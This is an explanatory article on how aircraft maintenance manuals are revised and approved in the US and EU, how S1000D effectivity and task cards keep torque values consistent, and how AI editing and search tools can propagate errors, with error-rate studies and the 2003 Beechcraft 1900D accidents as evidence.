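The airline has wide authority over its own text. Under eCFR's *Manual Requirements*, it must keep the manual current, show the date of the last revision, and give changes to its maintenance staff and the FAA representatives assigned to it. These rules generally do not require approval before each change. If the FAA later finds a maintenance programme inadequate, it notifies the airline, which must then change the programme. The airline has 30 days to ask for reconsideration, and a request suspends the order except in an emergency.

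Some airline procedures have stricter rules. Airlines need special authorisation, known as ETOPS, to fly twin-engine aircraft on routes far from a diversion airport. If an airline wants to substantially change the maintenance procedures it used to qualify, it must submit the change to the FAA and wait for the agency to finish its review. The airline's manual must also list the jobs that a second person must inspect. An edit that dropped the landing gear bolt from that list would remove the independent check, even if the torque value stayed the same.

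A repair station's own manual, which describes how the company works, must be acceptable to the FAA under eCFR's *Repair station manual*. Changing that manual does not authorise the repair station to change the torque values the aircraft manufacturer specifies.

### The European duty to report bad instructions

European maintenance organisations must use current maintenance data. For aircraft work, this data typically includes the main manuals, wiring diagrams and troubleshooting manuals, according to EASA's *Annex I to ED Decision 2021/009/R* (2021).

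Point 145.A.45 of the maintenance rules also requires an organisation to have procedures for recording any inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous instruction that its staff find in those documents and for notifying the author. Section 43.13, the American rule on following the manual, does not itself require this, though a technician may send a change request and a good employer will expect one.

The European organisation may modify a maintenance instruction in limited circumstances. It must follow a procedure in its exposition, the document that describes how it works and complies with the rules. It must also demonstrate that the change gives an equivalent or better standard of maintenance, and inform the type certificate holder. EASA's guidance allows such changes, for example, to use alternative tools or where the original instruction cannot achieve its purpose.

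This permission covers how to carry out a task, but not the engineering design of repairs and modifications. A workshop could change the order in which technicians remove two panels to reach the bolt, but it could not raise the bolt's torque from 40 to 45 newton metres, because the torque is part of the design. An AI drafting a modified instruction should therefore keep the method separate from the design limits, even when both are in one sentence.

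### How a change request reaches the publisher

Suppose a technician working on aircraft 120 finds that the manual gives the bolt's torque as 54 newton metres. The neighbouring bolts take much less, so 54 looks like a misprint for 45. The technician should not tighten the bolt to 45 and carry on, because that guess might be wrong.

At a large airline, a report of a manual error usually goes to the airline's engineering department first, then to the manufacturer's customer service engineer. According to Rogers, Hamblin and Chaparro (2008), in *Classification and Analysis of Errors Reported in Aircraft Maintenance Manuals*, this engineer verifies the error, identifies a solution and sends a change request to technical publications. To verify a torque value, someone has to check the engineering drawing, because another copy of the manual may contain the same misprint.

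Chaparro and Groff found that manufacturers then ranked the changes by factors such as manual chapter, importance, extent, and budget. Another writer reviewed the new text, which went through further checks before publication. The companies did only limited testing of procedures with real users. Their practices may well have improved since 2001, but the survey still shows where a request can be delayed or stopped.

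The publishing schedule causes one delay. Companies usually stopped accepting changes three to four weeks before releasing a revision, so later requests had to wait for the next one. If the problem could affect flight safety, the manufacturer acted immediately and often issued a temporary revision, a short official change that applies between scheduled revisions until a later one incorporates it. A temporary revision for the misprint might contain only the corrected torque, the page it affects and the aircraft it applies to. An AI that read the main page but missed the temporary revision would keep using the misprinted 54 in its drafts.

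The request may also fix only one airline's copy. Large airlines often have customised manuals, and Chaparro and Groff reported that manufacturers typically did not share one airline's requested changes with its competitors unless flight safety was involved. An AI working for the manufacturer could search the other manuals for the same confusing sentence. Each match would still need checking, because another airline may have different equipment.

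Customised manuals can also contain procedures that the airline wrote and the manufacturer did not approve. The manufacturer may print these with a note that the data came from the customer. Chaparro and Groff report that technicians often cannot tell the airline's text from the manufacturer's. An AI asked to tidy the page must therefore keep the note.

The route depends on technicians reporting problems. Rogers and colleagues note that technicians under pressure to return an aircraft to service may work around a bad procedure instead of contacting the manufacturer. An AI that drafted the change request from a short spoken complaint could make reporting easier. This use is fairly safe because the request does not itself alter the manual.

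### Who approves five kinds of edit

The first four rows below concern the manufacturer's manual for a large aeroplane. "Propose" here means to prepare the change, not just to report a problem, which anyone may do.

| Edit | Who may propose it | Who approves it in the US | Who approves it in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Manufacturer's technical writer, often after a user's request | Manufacturer, through its own publishing checks; section 25.1529 requires text acceptable to the FAA | Design approval holder, under 21.A.90C |
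| Clarified step | Manufacturer's writer or engineer | Manufacturer, on the same basis | Design approval holder, under 21.A.90C, if the step needs no new demonstration of compliance |
| Torque changed from 40 to 45 for a new bolt | Manufacturer's engineers | For the design change, the FAA if it is major, under 21.97, or a method acceptable to the FAA if it is minor, under 21.95; the manual text must be acceptable under 25.1529 | EASA for a major design change, under 21.A.97; EASA or an approved design organisation for a minor one, under 21.A.95 |
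| Changed airworthiness limitation | Design approval holder | The FAA or someone it has authorised, under Appendix H, paragraph H25.4 | Normally EASA, as a change to the type certificate |
| Operator's own procedure | Airline's engineering or maintenance staff; in Europe, also a maintenance organisation's staff | Airline, under 121.133 and 121.367; the FAA can require changes under 121.373 | Maintenance organisation for a modified instruction, under 145.A.45, after demonstrating an equivalent or better standard |

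The edits in the first and third rows can look the same on screen because each replaces one two-digit number with another. Correcting 54 to 45 restores the value on the drawing, while raising 40 to 45 carries a new design decision into the manual. The software can distinguish them only if it has the current drawing and a record of which aircraft the drawing covers.

A clarification can also change the technical content. "Tighten the bolt after fitting the pin" is clearer than "fit the pin and tighten the bolt", but it sets an order that the original may have left open. The writer has to ask an engineer whether the order matters before treating the edit as a change of wording only.

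### The same words in different documents

To use the table, an editor must know which document the text comes from. An AI may lack this information when it receives a paragraph without its heading. For example, someone may want to change the interval in the sentence "Inspect the landing gear bolt every 5,000 cycles" to 6,000.

If the sentence is a recommendation in the manufacturer's ordinary inspection schedule, the manufacturer may revise it and the FAA need only find the new text acceptable. If it is a mandatory interval in the airworthiness limitations, the FAA must approve the change. If it is in an airline's manual, who must approve the change depends on whether the airline chose 5,000 itself or copied it from the limitations. If an airworthiness directive requires the inspection, changing the airline's manual does not change the legal duty. The airline would need the regulator to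 change the directive or approve another way of complying with it.

A request to "make the manual consistent" is therefore risky. If the AI finds 6,000 in the ordinary schedule and 5,000 in the limitations section, it might choose 6,000 because that figure appears more often, and so propose relaxing a mandatory limit. Changing the ordinary schedule to 5,000 would be safer, but could still be wrong if the two passages cover different bolts or different aircraft.

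The software needs this information before it starts drafting, so the company should record each passage's document and section, owner, status with each regulator, and the engineering source for its values. It should take these details from its controlled document system, since the words "FAA-approved" at the front of a manual may describe only one section. If the status is missing, the software should ask for it and leave the passage unchanged. It can still report that the figures 5,000 and 6,000 don't match, so an engineer can find out which, if either, needs to change.

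## Keeping revisions, aircraft applicability and task cards consistent

Once the manufacturer has approved the new torque, it still has to replace the old one on every page, card and screen where a technician might look it up. Configuration control means tracking which version of each instruction applies to which aircraft. Technicians need the current text for the aircraft in the hangar, and anyone investigating a failure years later needs the text that the technician had when doing the work.

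### What the FAA expects of an electronic manual

Chapter 4 of Advisory Circular 120-78B, on electronic manuals, applies to airlines, repair stations and similar companies. The FAA did not intend it for the manuals that its certification rules require from manufacturers, so it covers an airline's copy of the torque value but not the manufacturer's original.

Users should be able to see how recent the text is, so each page of a manual should show the date of its latest revision. If the manual scrolls continuously, each section or block should show its own date. Airlines are required to display a date, under a requirement the FAA rewrote in its rule *Updating Manual Requirements To Accommodate Technology* (Federal Register, 2023). Paper manuals must have the date on every page, while electronic manuals must display it so that a person can "immediately ascertain" it. Scrolling within the open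 document to find it is acceptable.

Airlines for America, a trade association, asked the FAA for an alternative for systems that let technicians open only the latest revision. The FAA refused because having only one version on a website does not ensure that it is current.

Under the circular, companies should also either let users compare a revision with the previous version or explain the effect of the change. For the torque edit, a mark beside the new number and a note reading "45 newton metres from serial number 101 on" would be enough. If an AI wrote only "torque updated to 45", a technician who read just the revision notes could apply the new value to an older aircraft.

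The layout may vary between a tablet and a desktop computer, but the FAA wants the content to be identical for all users and easy to trace to the source document. This is a problem for an AI that rewrites procedures to suit each reader. If it gives an apprentice nine steps and an experienced mechanic four, they no longer have the same content. A tool that displays the approved text with its own explanation alongside would be easier to defend. Hiding steps that don't apply to the selected aircraft is different, because everyone who selects the same aircraft gets the same steps.

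Finally, the system should archive superseded text. The FAA's reasons for keeping it include reconstructing old maintenance instructions and investigating accidents. A record entry that cites revision 14 is of little use if the airline has deleted that revision. The archive should also remain intact when the airline moves to new software.

### How S1000D divides a manual

S1000D is an international standard for producing technical publications. Its *Overview* traces the standard to the early 1980s, when a European industry group set out to harmonise civil and military aircraft documents. The group started from ATA 100, the specification that most civil airline projects then used.

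The S1000D standard divides a manual into data modules, which are self-contained units such as the procedure for installing one bolt. The publisher keeps them in a common source database and assembles manuals from them. Two manuals can use the same module, so one correction can apply to both. But S1000D does not define how the database should work, so a publisher that wants it to list every document using a module has to make sure the software can do so.

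Each module has a content section, which the technician reads, and an identification and status section, which helps the publisher manage the module. The second section's fields include those below, according to *Chapter 3.2* (2016) of the standard from ASD, the European trade association that first developed it.

| Field | What it might contain for the torque edit |
|---|---|
| Module code | The aircraft model, the landing gear bolt and the task of installing it |
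| Issue number and date | Issue 7, with its date, replacing issue 6 |
| Language | English |
| Applicability | The aircraft that the module covers |
| Quality assurance status | Whether someone has verified this issue |
| Reason for update | New bolt and torque from serial number 101 on |

Three digits in a data module's code give the type of information it contains. In Adobe's *Manage data modules*, a help page for publishing software, 520 means a removal procedure and 941 means illustrated parts data. Software can therefore find the other modules about the same bolt by looking for codes that differ only in those digits.

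A module's quality assurance status may no longer be accurate after an edit. PTC's *Verification Page*, another software help page, describes how a publisher can record whether someone verified the module at a desk, on the product itself, or both. A desk check against the drawing is the better test of a torque value, because a wrench can tighten a bolt to an incorrect 54 newton metres as easily as to the correct 45. If the software carries the status forward from issue 6 to issue 7, a torque value changed in issue 7 will appear verified even though nobody checked it.

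The standard also changes. Its latest version is Issue 6, and according to S1000D, moving data to a new major version requires some human intervention. An AI could help with the conversion, but it would then edit the markup of every module at once, including the parts that determine which aircraft each step applies to.

ATA iSpec 2200 is the airline industry's successor to ATA 100. Chaparro and Groff describe it as voluntary guidance on format, from chapter organisation to headings and fonts, that leaves the content to the publisher. Its main unit is the manual, which is divided into chapters and tasks. An S1000D module, by contrast, can exist before anyone decides which manuals will include it. Software can find tasks and effectivity in either format, but under iSpec 2200 the same torque value is more likely to exist as separate copies in several manuals, each with its own revision schedule.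 S1000D reduces this duplication only if writers reuse modules instead of copying them.

### How effectivity works

In S1000D, effectivity is called applicability. Adobe explains that a publisher can set it for a whole module or for one element, such as a step. The markup is a small logical test. *S1000D Issue 4.0.1 Tagging and Authoring Guidelines* (Junod, Moore and Deuell, 2014), a guide for US Navy publishers, describes the markup using bicycles as the example product.

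The test compares a property, such as the serial number, with a list of permitted values. A tilde marks a range and a vertical bar separates entries, so "001~002|005~010" means products 1, 2 and 5 to 10. Writers can join several tests with "and" or "or". When someone selects an aircraft, the software evaluates each test and removes any step for which the result is false.

The bolt installation module would need two versions of the tightening step:

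| Instruction | Serial numbers |
|---|---|
| Tighten the bolt to 40 newton metres | 001~100 |
| Tighten the bolt to 45 newton metres | 101~999 |

"From serial number 101 on" has no upper limit, so the second range ends at the highest number the project allows, assumed here to be 999. The old step has to stay, with its range now ending at 100, because an AI that replaces 40 with 45 deletes the correct instruction for a hundred aircraft.

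Serial numbers alone may not be enough to determine which step applies. Suppose a service bulletin lets owners fit the newer bolt to aircraft 1 to 100. The torque for those aircraft then depends on whether the newer bolt has been fitted. S1000D can handle this by separating attributes that normally stay the same, such as a serial number, from conditions that may change in service, such as a modification. The 45 newton metre step would apply to aircraft 101 and above, and to any of aircraft 1 to 100 on which the owner has carried out the bulletin.

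The publisher keeps these definitions in three tables, covering the attributes, the conditions and each product. The product table can only be as accurate as the maintenance records behind it. If a record wrongly shows that aircraft 90 has the newer bolt, the software will display 45 for that aircraft even though nobody has edited the manual. Chaparro and Groff found that a manufacturer may not know an aircraft's configuration after another company has modified it, so the airline's records are usually the better source.

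A writer can also add a readable label, such as "SN: 101 on", beside the logical test. In the Navy's system, the publishing software uses the test and discards the label. If an AI corrected the label but left the test as "001~999", a reviewer who read only the label would probably approve the edit, and the software would show 45 for every aircraft. The reviewer should check the finished page for at least aircraft 100 and 101.

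This markup is easy to get wrong. Junod and colleagues' guide to writing it includes an example that defines two effectivity labels, "app-0001" and "app-0002", but some of the example's steps refer to "appl-001" and "appl-002", which it never defines. One instruction for the second bicycle names that bicycle's detergent in one attribute but links to the first bicycle's detergent in another. Both look like copying errors.

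### Copying instructions onto task cards

Point 145.A.45 of the European maintenance rules requires an organisation preparing a task card either to transcribe the maintenance data accurately or to refer precisely to the task in the manual. The organisation must transcribe complex tasks and divide them into clear stages, so that the signed card shows that the technicians completed the whole job. If a customer airline wants its own cards used, the organisation may use them, but it must have a procedure to make sure that staff complete them correctly.

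A card reading "tighten the bolt as specified in the current installation task" contains no torque value that can go out of date. But the technician has to stop and open the manual, and technicians already spend much of their time looking things up. A card that includes the torque is quicker to use, but it may become outdated when the manual is next revised.

Many manufacturers generate task cards automatically from the manual, while many airlines write their own, according to Chaparro and Groff. The software should probably copy the torque value from the manual's current module each time it prints a card, and print the module's issue number beside it. An AI could arrange the steps and improve the wording, but it should not retype the torque value. The card should also expire soon after printing, because the printed copy will not change if the manual does.

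### Following the torque edit through the documents

The manufacturer can treat its documents as a graph, with an arrow from each source to every document that takes the torque value from it. In the invented example below, one airline flies aircraft 80 to 130 and another flies aircraft 1 to 60. Each line takes the value from the line it branches from.

```
Engineering drawing
├── Torque table, landing gear
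│   ├── Bolt installation module
│   │   ├── Manufacturer's task card
│   │   ├── First airline's manual
│   │   │   ├── First airline's task card
│   │   │   │   └── Spanish translation of that card
│   │   │   └── AI search index
│   │   └── Second airline's manual
│   └── Hard landing inspection module
│       └── First airline's manual (same document as above)
└── Workshop manual for the landing gear leg
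```

To find the affected documents, the software starts at the drawing and lists everything that takes the value directly from it. It then does the same for each document on the list, skipping any it has already visited, until it finds nothing new. The first airline's manual comes up twice because it repeats the torque from two modules, and an editor has to correct both passages.

That search finds only the arrows that somebody recorded. If an employee of the first airline typed its task card by hand in 2019, the software may have no link to it. A second search should look for the bolt's name, both part numbers (7301-1 and 7301-2), and the torque in other units. A card written in pound-feet would give about 29.5, so a search for "40" would miss it. A language model could help by recognising a different name for the same bolt, or a Spanish phrase for tightening torque. Someone should check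 each match and add any missing arrow.

Even after both searches, the list may be incomplete, because a contractor may have a copy that the manufacturer cannot search. Chaparro and Groff also reported that some operators had let their manual subscriptions lapse for 20 or 30 years and received only information that directly affected flight safety. The manufacturer therefore needs a list of who holds each manual as well as a list of its documents.

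The next step is to compare each document's effectivity with the edit's. If the document covers only aircraft below 101, the value stays at 40. If it covers only aircraft from 101 on, 45 replaces 40. If it covers both groups, it needs both values.

| Document | What it covers | Correct change |
|---|---|---|
| Torque table, installation module and hard landing inspection | All aircraft | Keep 40 for aircraft 1 to 100 and add 45 from 101 on |
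| Manufacturer's task card | One aircraft each time it is printed | Generate it again from the new installation module |
| First airline's manual and task card | Aircraft 80 to 130 | Give both values with their serial numbers |
| Spanish translation | Aircraft 80 to 130 | Make the same change as in the English card |
| AI search index | The first airline's manual | Rebuild it from the new revision |
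| Second airline's manual | Aircraft 1 to 60 | Leave it at 40 |
| Workshop manual | Landing gear legs, usually off the aircraft | Give both values by the leg's part number |

The workshop manual is the hardest case because a leg on a bench may have no aircraft serial number attached to it, so the technician can't use "from 101 on" to choose the torque. The manufacturer's engineers have to work out which legs take which bolt. The parts catalogue is not in the graph because it lists no torque, but it must also show that the bolt changes at aircraft 101.

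These documents will not all change on the same day. Chaparro and Groff describe a "document lag", in which engineering data arrives too late for a revision and the manual doesn't match the aircraft on delivery. Aircraft 101 could leave the factory with the newer bolt and a manual that still gives 40. Translation adds another delay. The first airline could withdraw the Spanish card until the new one is ready, or correct the torque and serial numbers immediately, since they need little translation.

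### A missed task card

Suppose the first airline updates its manual but misses its handwritten task card. A technician on aircraft 120 follows the card, tightens the newer bolt to 40 newton metres and signs. The bolt is now about 11 percent below its specified torque. An inspector who checks the work against the card will find nothing wrong, because the card still lists the old value.

The signed card at least gives the airline a way to trace the mistake. If the card shows its revision, the airline can search its records for every aircraft from 101 on that had the job done to that revision. Otherwise, it may have to check every aircraft from 101 on that has had the bolt installed since the change.

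The airline could have caught the problem earlier by recording the source of each card. If a card came from revision 14 of the manual and the current revision is 15, the software can show a warning and withhold the card until someone compares it with the new text. Many of these warnings will be for cards that need no change, since most revisions affect only some pages. Recording the issue of each module instead of the whole manual would reduce unnecessary warnings and make staff less tempted to ignore them.

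### The new torque on aircraft 90

Suppose the airline finds every document, but an AI enters the changeover as serial number 90 instead of 101. Aircraft 90 still has the older bolt, so its technician tightens it to 45 newton metres, which is 12.5 percent too much.

The mistake is easier to notice if the AI changes only the new step's range. The ranges are then "001~100" for a torque of 40 and "090~999" for 45. They overlap, so the technician on aircraft 90 sees two conflicting instructions and has good reason to stop. If the AI also changes the old range to "001~089", every aircraft has exactly one torque, and the technician sees only 45 because the software has removed the other step.

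An automatic check for gaps and overlaps would pass the second version. To catch the error, the check has to compare the changeover with the engineering drawing, and also with the service bulletin status if owners can fit the newer bolt to older aircraft. A technician who knows that aircraft 90 normally takes 40 might still notice the problem, but a contractor seeing the aircraft for the first time probably wouldn't.

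### When an AI search index is out of date

An AI search tool usually works from its own copy of the manual. The software splits the text into short passages, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores these in an index. When a technician asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, retrieves the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the language model, which writes an answer.

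If the airline publishes revision 15 but leaves the index at revision 14, the tool will keep retrieving the old torque of 40 newton metres for aircraft 120. The language model may copy that passage exactly and still give the technician the wrong torque. Instructing the model to be more accurate will not help, because the new value is not in the text it receives.

If the airline adds revision 15 to the index without removing revision 14, the model could receive the old passage, the new one or both. The two passages differ in little more than one number, so they will score almost equally well against the question. The airline must keep revision 14 in its archive but should exclude it from ordinary searches.

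Splitting the text can also separate a torque value from the aircraft it applies to. If "aircraft from serial number 101 on" is in a heading and "tighten to 45 newton metres" is in the next passage, the tool may retrieve the second without the first. Someone working on serial number 90 would then get text from the current manual that is wrong for that aircraft.

The remedy is to store the document, revision, effective dates and effectivity with every passage. Before searching, the tool should ask which aircraft the question concerns and get the number of the revision in force from the airline's document control system. It should then search only passages that match that aircraft and revision. It should not assume that the newest revision in its index is current, for the reason the FAA gave Airlines for America. If the document control system lists revision 15 and the index stops at 14, the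 tool should decline to answer and open the manual. The same checks should apply to temporary revisions.

Each answer should show the approved passage with its revision date and the aircraft serial numbers it covers, so that the technician can check the torque without relying on the model's wording. The tool should also save the revision and passages it used, because running the question again later would retrieve the current text. If someone asks why a technician tightened aircraft 120's bolt to 40, the airline can then look up what the tool retrieved that day.

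An investigator may need superseded instructions, and the same labels let the tool find them. The investigator enters the date of the work, and the tool searches the revision in force on that date. The tool should clearly mark the result as historical, because a technician could otherwise find the old page on a shared screen and use it for the next job.

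## What errors published manuals contain

Even the current revision of the manual for the right aircraft can contain instructions that have been wrong or incomplete since the manufacturer first published them. The most detailed count of these defects comes from change requests, because the people who submit them have usually just tried to do the job.

### What users asked manufacturers to change

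Rogers and colleagues obtained 467 change requests about maintenance manuals from four manufacturers, two of business jets and two of commercial aircraft. Many requests asked for several changes, so the researchers counted 879 changes. They sorted each by type and reason, and noted whether the user wanted the publisher to add, change or delete something.

| Type of error | Average share | What it includes |
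|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 42.5% | Steps, their order, alternative methods, tests and inspections, cautions and warnings |
| Language | 29.9% | Typing errors, grammar and terminology, clarity, incorrect information |
| Technical | 16.5% | Tools, parts, values and tolerances |
| Graphics | 8.1% | Part diagrams, dimensions, captions |
| Effectivity | 12.0% at one manufacturer, none elsewhere | Which aircraft a procedure applies to |

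The shares are averages across the manufacturers, which supplied unequal numbers of requests. The researchers later added a category for effectivity because a single manufacturer had received enough requests about it to justify one.

Four researchers sorted the requests into categories. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. They scored 0.78, which is excellent by the usual convention, but they measured it on only 25 of the requests, too few to test the rarer categories well.

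Of the changes users requested, 50.7 percent would have added information to the manual, 39.8 percent would have altered existing text and 9.5 percent would have deleted text. The largest group, 30.6 percent of all changes, concerned individual steps, and in about seven out of ten of those the user wanted a step added. Users asked for a missing test or inspection in another 5.1 percent, and for a missing caution or warning in 2.4 percent. Together, missing steps, checks and warnings made up about 29 percent of the requested changes.

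The language category is less about wording than its name suggests. Typing and grammar errors came to about a third of one percent. Clarity accounted for 22 percent, but more than half of those users wanted extra information, not a better sentence. Another 10.5 percent were about incorrect information within a step. (These three figures add up to about 33 percent instead of 29.9, so they are only approximate.)

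Based on these figures, an AI allowed to fix spelling and reword or cut unclear sentences, but not to add facts, could handle fewer than one in ten requests.

The flight controls, landing gear and powerplant chapters accounted for 42 percent of the requests. In the first two, users asked for additions about twice as often as changes, while most of the powerplant errors were technical. The researchers suggest that these systems are complex and have more procedures, and that people are more inclined to report problems with them because safety is at stake.

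Omissions in these chapters are also especially serious. *Maintenance Error Data* (2011), a review by the Human Factors Group of Britain's Royal Aeronautical Society, describes the UK regulator's study of 3,982 maintenance incidents. The high-risk incidents most often involved engines, landing gear and flight controls. Those incidents had many causes besides manuals, but an omission in the invented bolt's chapter deserves more attention than one in the chapter on cabin furnishings.

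### The errors nobody reports

The study covers only the problems that users chose to report in change requests. Customer service staff and engineers then rejected some of those requests. They gave priority to safety problems and technical errors, so misspellings could be common in manuals but rare among the requests. The study also can't give an error rate per page because it didn't count pages.

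*Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals, Phase 2 Report* (Chaparro, Groff and colleagues, 2002) surveyed 377 technicians about the manuals they used. When they found an error, 53 percent reported it only occasionally, rarely or never. In interviews and written comments, technicians often complained that they heard nothing back or that the error stayed in the manual.

Most respondents thought the manuals were fairly accurate. More than half said they rarely or never found errors in text (54 percent), illustrations (63 percent) or diagrams (66 percent). Respondents were much less satisfied with how well the procedures suited the work. Forty-seven percent disagreed that the manual described the easiest way to do a job, and 54 percent disagreed that its writers understood how respondents did maintenance.

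Eighteen percent of technicians said that unclear procedures had at least "occasionally" led them to damage parts, 20 percent to assemble something incorrectly, and 25 percent to adjust or rig a system incorrectly. For each kind of mistake, fewer than 40 percent said it had never happened. Five percent said that an unclear manual had at least occasionally led to the release of an unairworthy aircraft, and another 19 percent said this had happened rarely.

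These answers are from memory, and most of those about large aircraft came from one airline and one maintenance company. But the technicians' answers about their own habits closely matched those in an earlier Australian survey. For example, 33 percent said they sometimes chose parts without consulting the parts catalogue, compared with 34 percent in Australia.

### Why steps go missing

Chaparro and Groff's earlier survey of five manufacturers helps explain why procedures can be accurate but incomplete. Writers seldom had access to an aircraft, so they usually worked from engineering documents alone. Only one company had tested all its scheduled maintenance procedures, and only for its two newest models. Three others tested a procedure if the writer was unsure of it or users had complained, and the writer or a company mechanic usually did the test. The fifth tested procedures on prototypes,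 but repeated design changes made much of the testing irrelevant.

Many procedures began as factory assembly instructions, according to Rogers and colleagues. A factory installs a whole system and tests it once, but a technician who replaces one part may find that the manual contains only the long test for the whole system. In other cases, the manual describes how to remove a component but doesn't mention the structure that blocks it. An engineer who checks such a procedure against the drawing will probably approve it, because everything in it is correct.

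Chaparro and Groff found a few wrong part numbers and torque settings, but most technical errors seemed to come from attempts to speed up writing with computers. For example, writers had copied text from a similar aircraft's manual or failed to update links to images. Using a language model to adapt an existing procedure for a new aircraft would risk the same kind of error.

The companies were poorly placed to learn from these errors, because only one kept a detailed database of them and tried to trace where they came from. Employees feared that managers would use such records against them, and companies worried about lawsuits and regulators. Chaparro and Groff recommended in *Survey of Aviation Maintenance Technical Manuals, Phase 3 Report* that manufacturers keep a history of reported errors and tell technicians what happened to their requests. They also wanted the industry to agree on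 how to choose which procedures to test systematically.

### Incident reports

Incident reports suggest a similar ranking. Pilots, technicians and other aviation workers can report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In a 2008 paper, Lattanzio, Patankar and Kanki identified 458 of these reports that described procedural errors in maintenance, then analysed the 46 most representative in detail. According to Rogers and colleagues, 48 percent of the 46 described missing information. Incorrect information, conflicting information and text that was difficult to interpret each appeared in 19 percent.

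The Flight Safety Foundation presents the 48 percent as a share of all 458 reports, but it represents about 22 reports. That would be weak evidence by itself. It is more persuasive alongside the change requests, because people write those for a different reason and send them to a different organisation.

Larger studies also find problems with information, but they define information very broadly. The RAeS Human Factors Group cites a study of about 1,600 NASA maintenance reports, 44 percent of which described errors in information sources. *Analyses of Organizational and Individual Factors Leading to Maintenance Errors* (2001) examined 939 reports and found poor procedures or information to be the leading organisational factor.

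Chaparro and colleagues point out that incorrect data was a factor in only a small number of the information-related incidents, so it would be wrong to conclude that faulty manuals cause almost half of maintenance incidents. More often, the technician had misunderstood the instructions, not consulted them or preferred another method. The manual may still be partly at fault in these cases, they argue, because people are less likely to use instructions that are hard to follow.

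### Two Beechcraft accidents in 2003

On 8 January 2003, Air Midwest Flight 5481, a Beechcraft 1900D, crashed just after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people on board. Less than two days earlier, a mechanic had adjusted the cables that move the elevator, the part of the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The adjustment limited the elevator's downward movement to about 7 degrees, half of what the manufacturer specified. The aircraft was also too heavy towards the tail. Neither problem alone would have caused the loss of control, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA about this accident and another in 2003.

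The manual had no separate procedure for adjusting the cable tension. Officials at the airline and the manufacturer, Raytheon, expected mechanics to do the entire rigging procedure, but neither the manual nor the airline's work card stated this. The mechanic chose which steps to do and skipped nine that applied.

One of the nine was a calibration of the flight data recorder, which would have required the mechanic to move the elevator down 14 degrees. The elevator could no longer move that far, so attempting the calibration would probably have exposed the mistake. The inspector knew that the mechanic was doing only some of the steps, but believed that the manufacturer didn't intend anyone to follow them all. The inspector was also training the mechanic on that task, which made the inspection less independent.

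The procedure also lacked a final functional check, in which one person moves the control wheel all the way forward and back while another measures the elevator's movement. Raytheon added one on 12 February, five weeks after the accident. The check would have given the mechanic and inspector another chance to catch the bad adjustment, although its absence did not cause the error.

The second accident involved an incorrect drawing. On 26 August 2003, Colgan Air Flight 9446, another 1900D, crashed into the sea near Yarmouth, Massachusetts, minutes after take-off. Both pilots died, and there were no passengers. It was the aircraft's first flight since technicians replaced a cable for the elevator trim tabs, small surfaces that reduce the force a pilot needs to hold the controls. They routed the cable so that the manual trim wheel worked in reverse.

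The cable winds around a drum in the cockpit. The manual's drawing showed the drum backwards, with the two ends of the cable coming off the wrong sides. But the NTSB's *Factual Report* shows that the drawing alone could not easily have caused the accident. The drum fits only one way round. To reverse the trim, someone would have had to ignore the drawing's arrow marking the forward direction and then cross the cables once along their route. The two technicians said they had consulted the manual and that the drawing hadn't confused them.

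The mechanics' work had other problems. When replacing the cable, they marked the pulleys with a "T" instead of using a lead wire as the manual specified. The day shift had already removed the drum and left no handover notes, though neither the manual nor the airline required any.

A proper check should have caught the reversal. A technician and the inspector said they had tested the trim successfully. But when investigators deliberately misrouted the cable on a demonstration aircraft, the tabs moved in the opposite direction to the trim wheel, and anyone checking the tabs' direction could have seen this. The cockpit recording also contained no sign that the pilots had done the checklist for the first flight of the day, which included a test of the electric trim.

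The manual made a poor check more likely. Its chapter on replacing the cable contained no test of the finished work and did not refer to the chapter that had one. This omission arguably mattered more than the drawing, because a good test would have revealed the reversed trim whatever its cause.

In its final finding, which Rogers and colleagues quote, the NTSB named the improper replacement of the cable and the inadequate check afterwards as the probable cause. It listed the drawing and the pilots' failure to follow the checklist as contributing factors.

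A Raytheon spokesman told the Manassas Journal Messenger (*Faulty maintenance blamed in Colgan Air crash*) that the Beechcraft 1900 series had flown safely with this manual for 20 years and more than 12 million hours, and that mechanics had found the flawed drawing only after the accident. Years of safe use are therefore weak evidence that a page is correct. An AI should not treat a figure as verified just because it has stayed in the manual through many revisions.

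Regulators soon ordered corrections. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Raytheon Aircraft Company Beech Models 1900, 1900C, and 1900D Airplanes* (2003), published on 10 October, required operators to correct the trim procedures and add a temporary revision to the manual. *Elevator Trim System* (2003), the version from Australia's regulator, CASA, required operators to mark the wrong figure with a pen and insert the right one.

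On 16 October, a third aircraft of the series, operated by CommutAir, flew with an incorrectly installed trim wheel. The NTSB found that the mechanic had not done the test that the new directive required. Insufficient information in the manufacturer's manual was again a factor, according to the trade publication AIN (2007).

Raytheon later warned operators about another misleading drawing, of the rudder trim cable. AIN reported that an operator had installed the cable and found that the tab moved the wrong way. A manufacturer that finds one reversed drawing should evidently check the drawings of similar parts too.

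### Recent reports

A newer case shows how a badly written condition can lead technicians to install the wrong part on an aircraft. In *Aviation Maintenance Heroes*, a May 2026 newsletter from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, an airline employee describes a call from maintenance less than an hour before a Boeing 737 was due to leave. The technicians had removed a navigation unit whose part number ended in 06 and had only an 04 in stock. The parts catalogue was confusing, so they asked whether they could use the 04.

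The unit stores tables of magnetic variation, the difference between true and magnetic north, which changes over the years. The 04 has tables for 2005 and 2015, and the 06 has tables for 2015 and 2025. The catalogue stated that either unit could replace the other with the 2015 tables activated "or requires incorporation of" a service bulletin that activates the 2025 tables.

The employee knew that the manufacturer had incorporated the bulletin when it built this aircraft. They took the wording to mean that either unit was therefore acceptable, and approved the 04. Further research, completed while the aircraft was in the air, showed that the bulletin ruled out the 04 because that unit has no 2025 tables. The employee asked for the aircraft to be held at its destination until technicians had replaced the unit.

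An AI asked to clarify that sentence could easily make it worse by writing "The two units are interchangeable," which is much easier to read but false for this aircraft. A correct version would restrict the swap to aircraft without the bulletin. Because the original sentence is ambiguous, the writer would have to learn of that restriction from the units' specifications.

In another report from the same newsletter, a technician had added 1.5 quarts of oil to an engine to bring it up to the "FULL" band, as the manual instructed. A colleague then wrote that the engine was overfilled and needed draining to a "1-quart low mark". The technician could find no such instruction in the manual and suggested following the manual or creating an approved work card, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the lower level was a real limit or just local habit.

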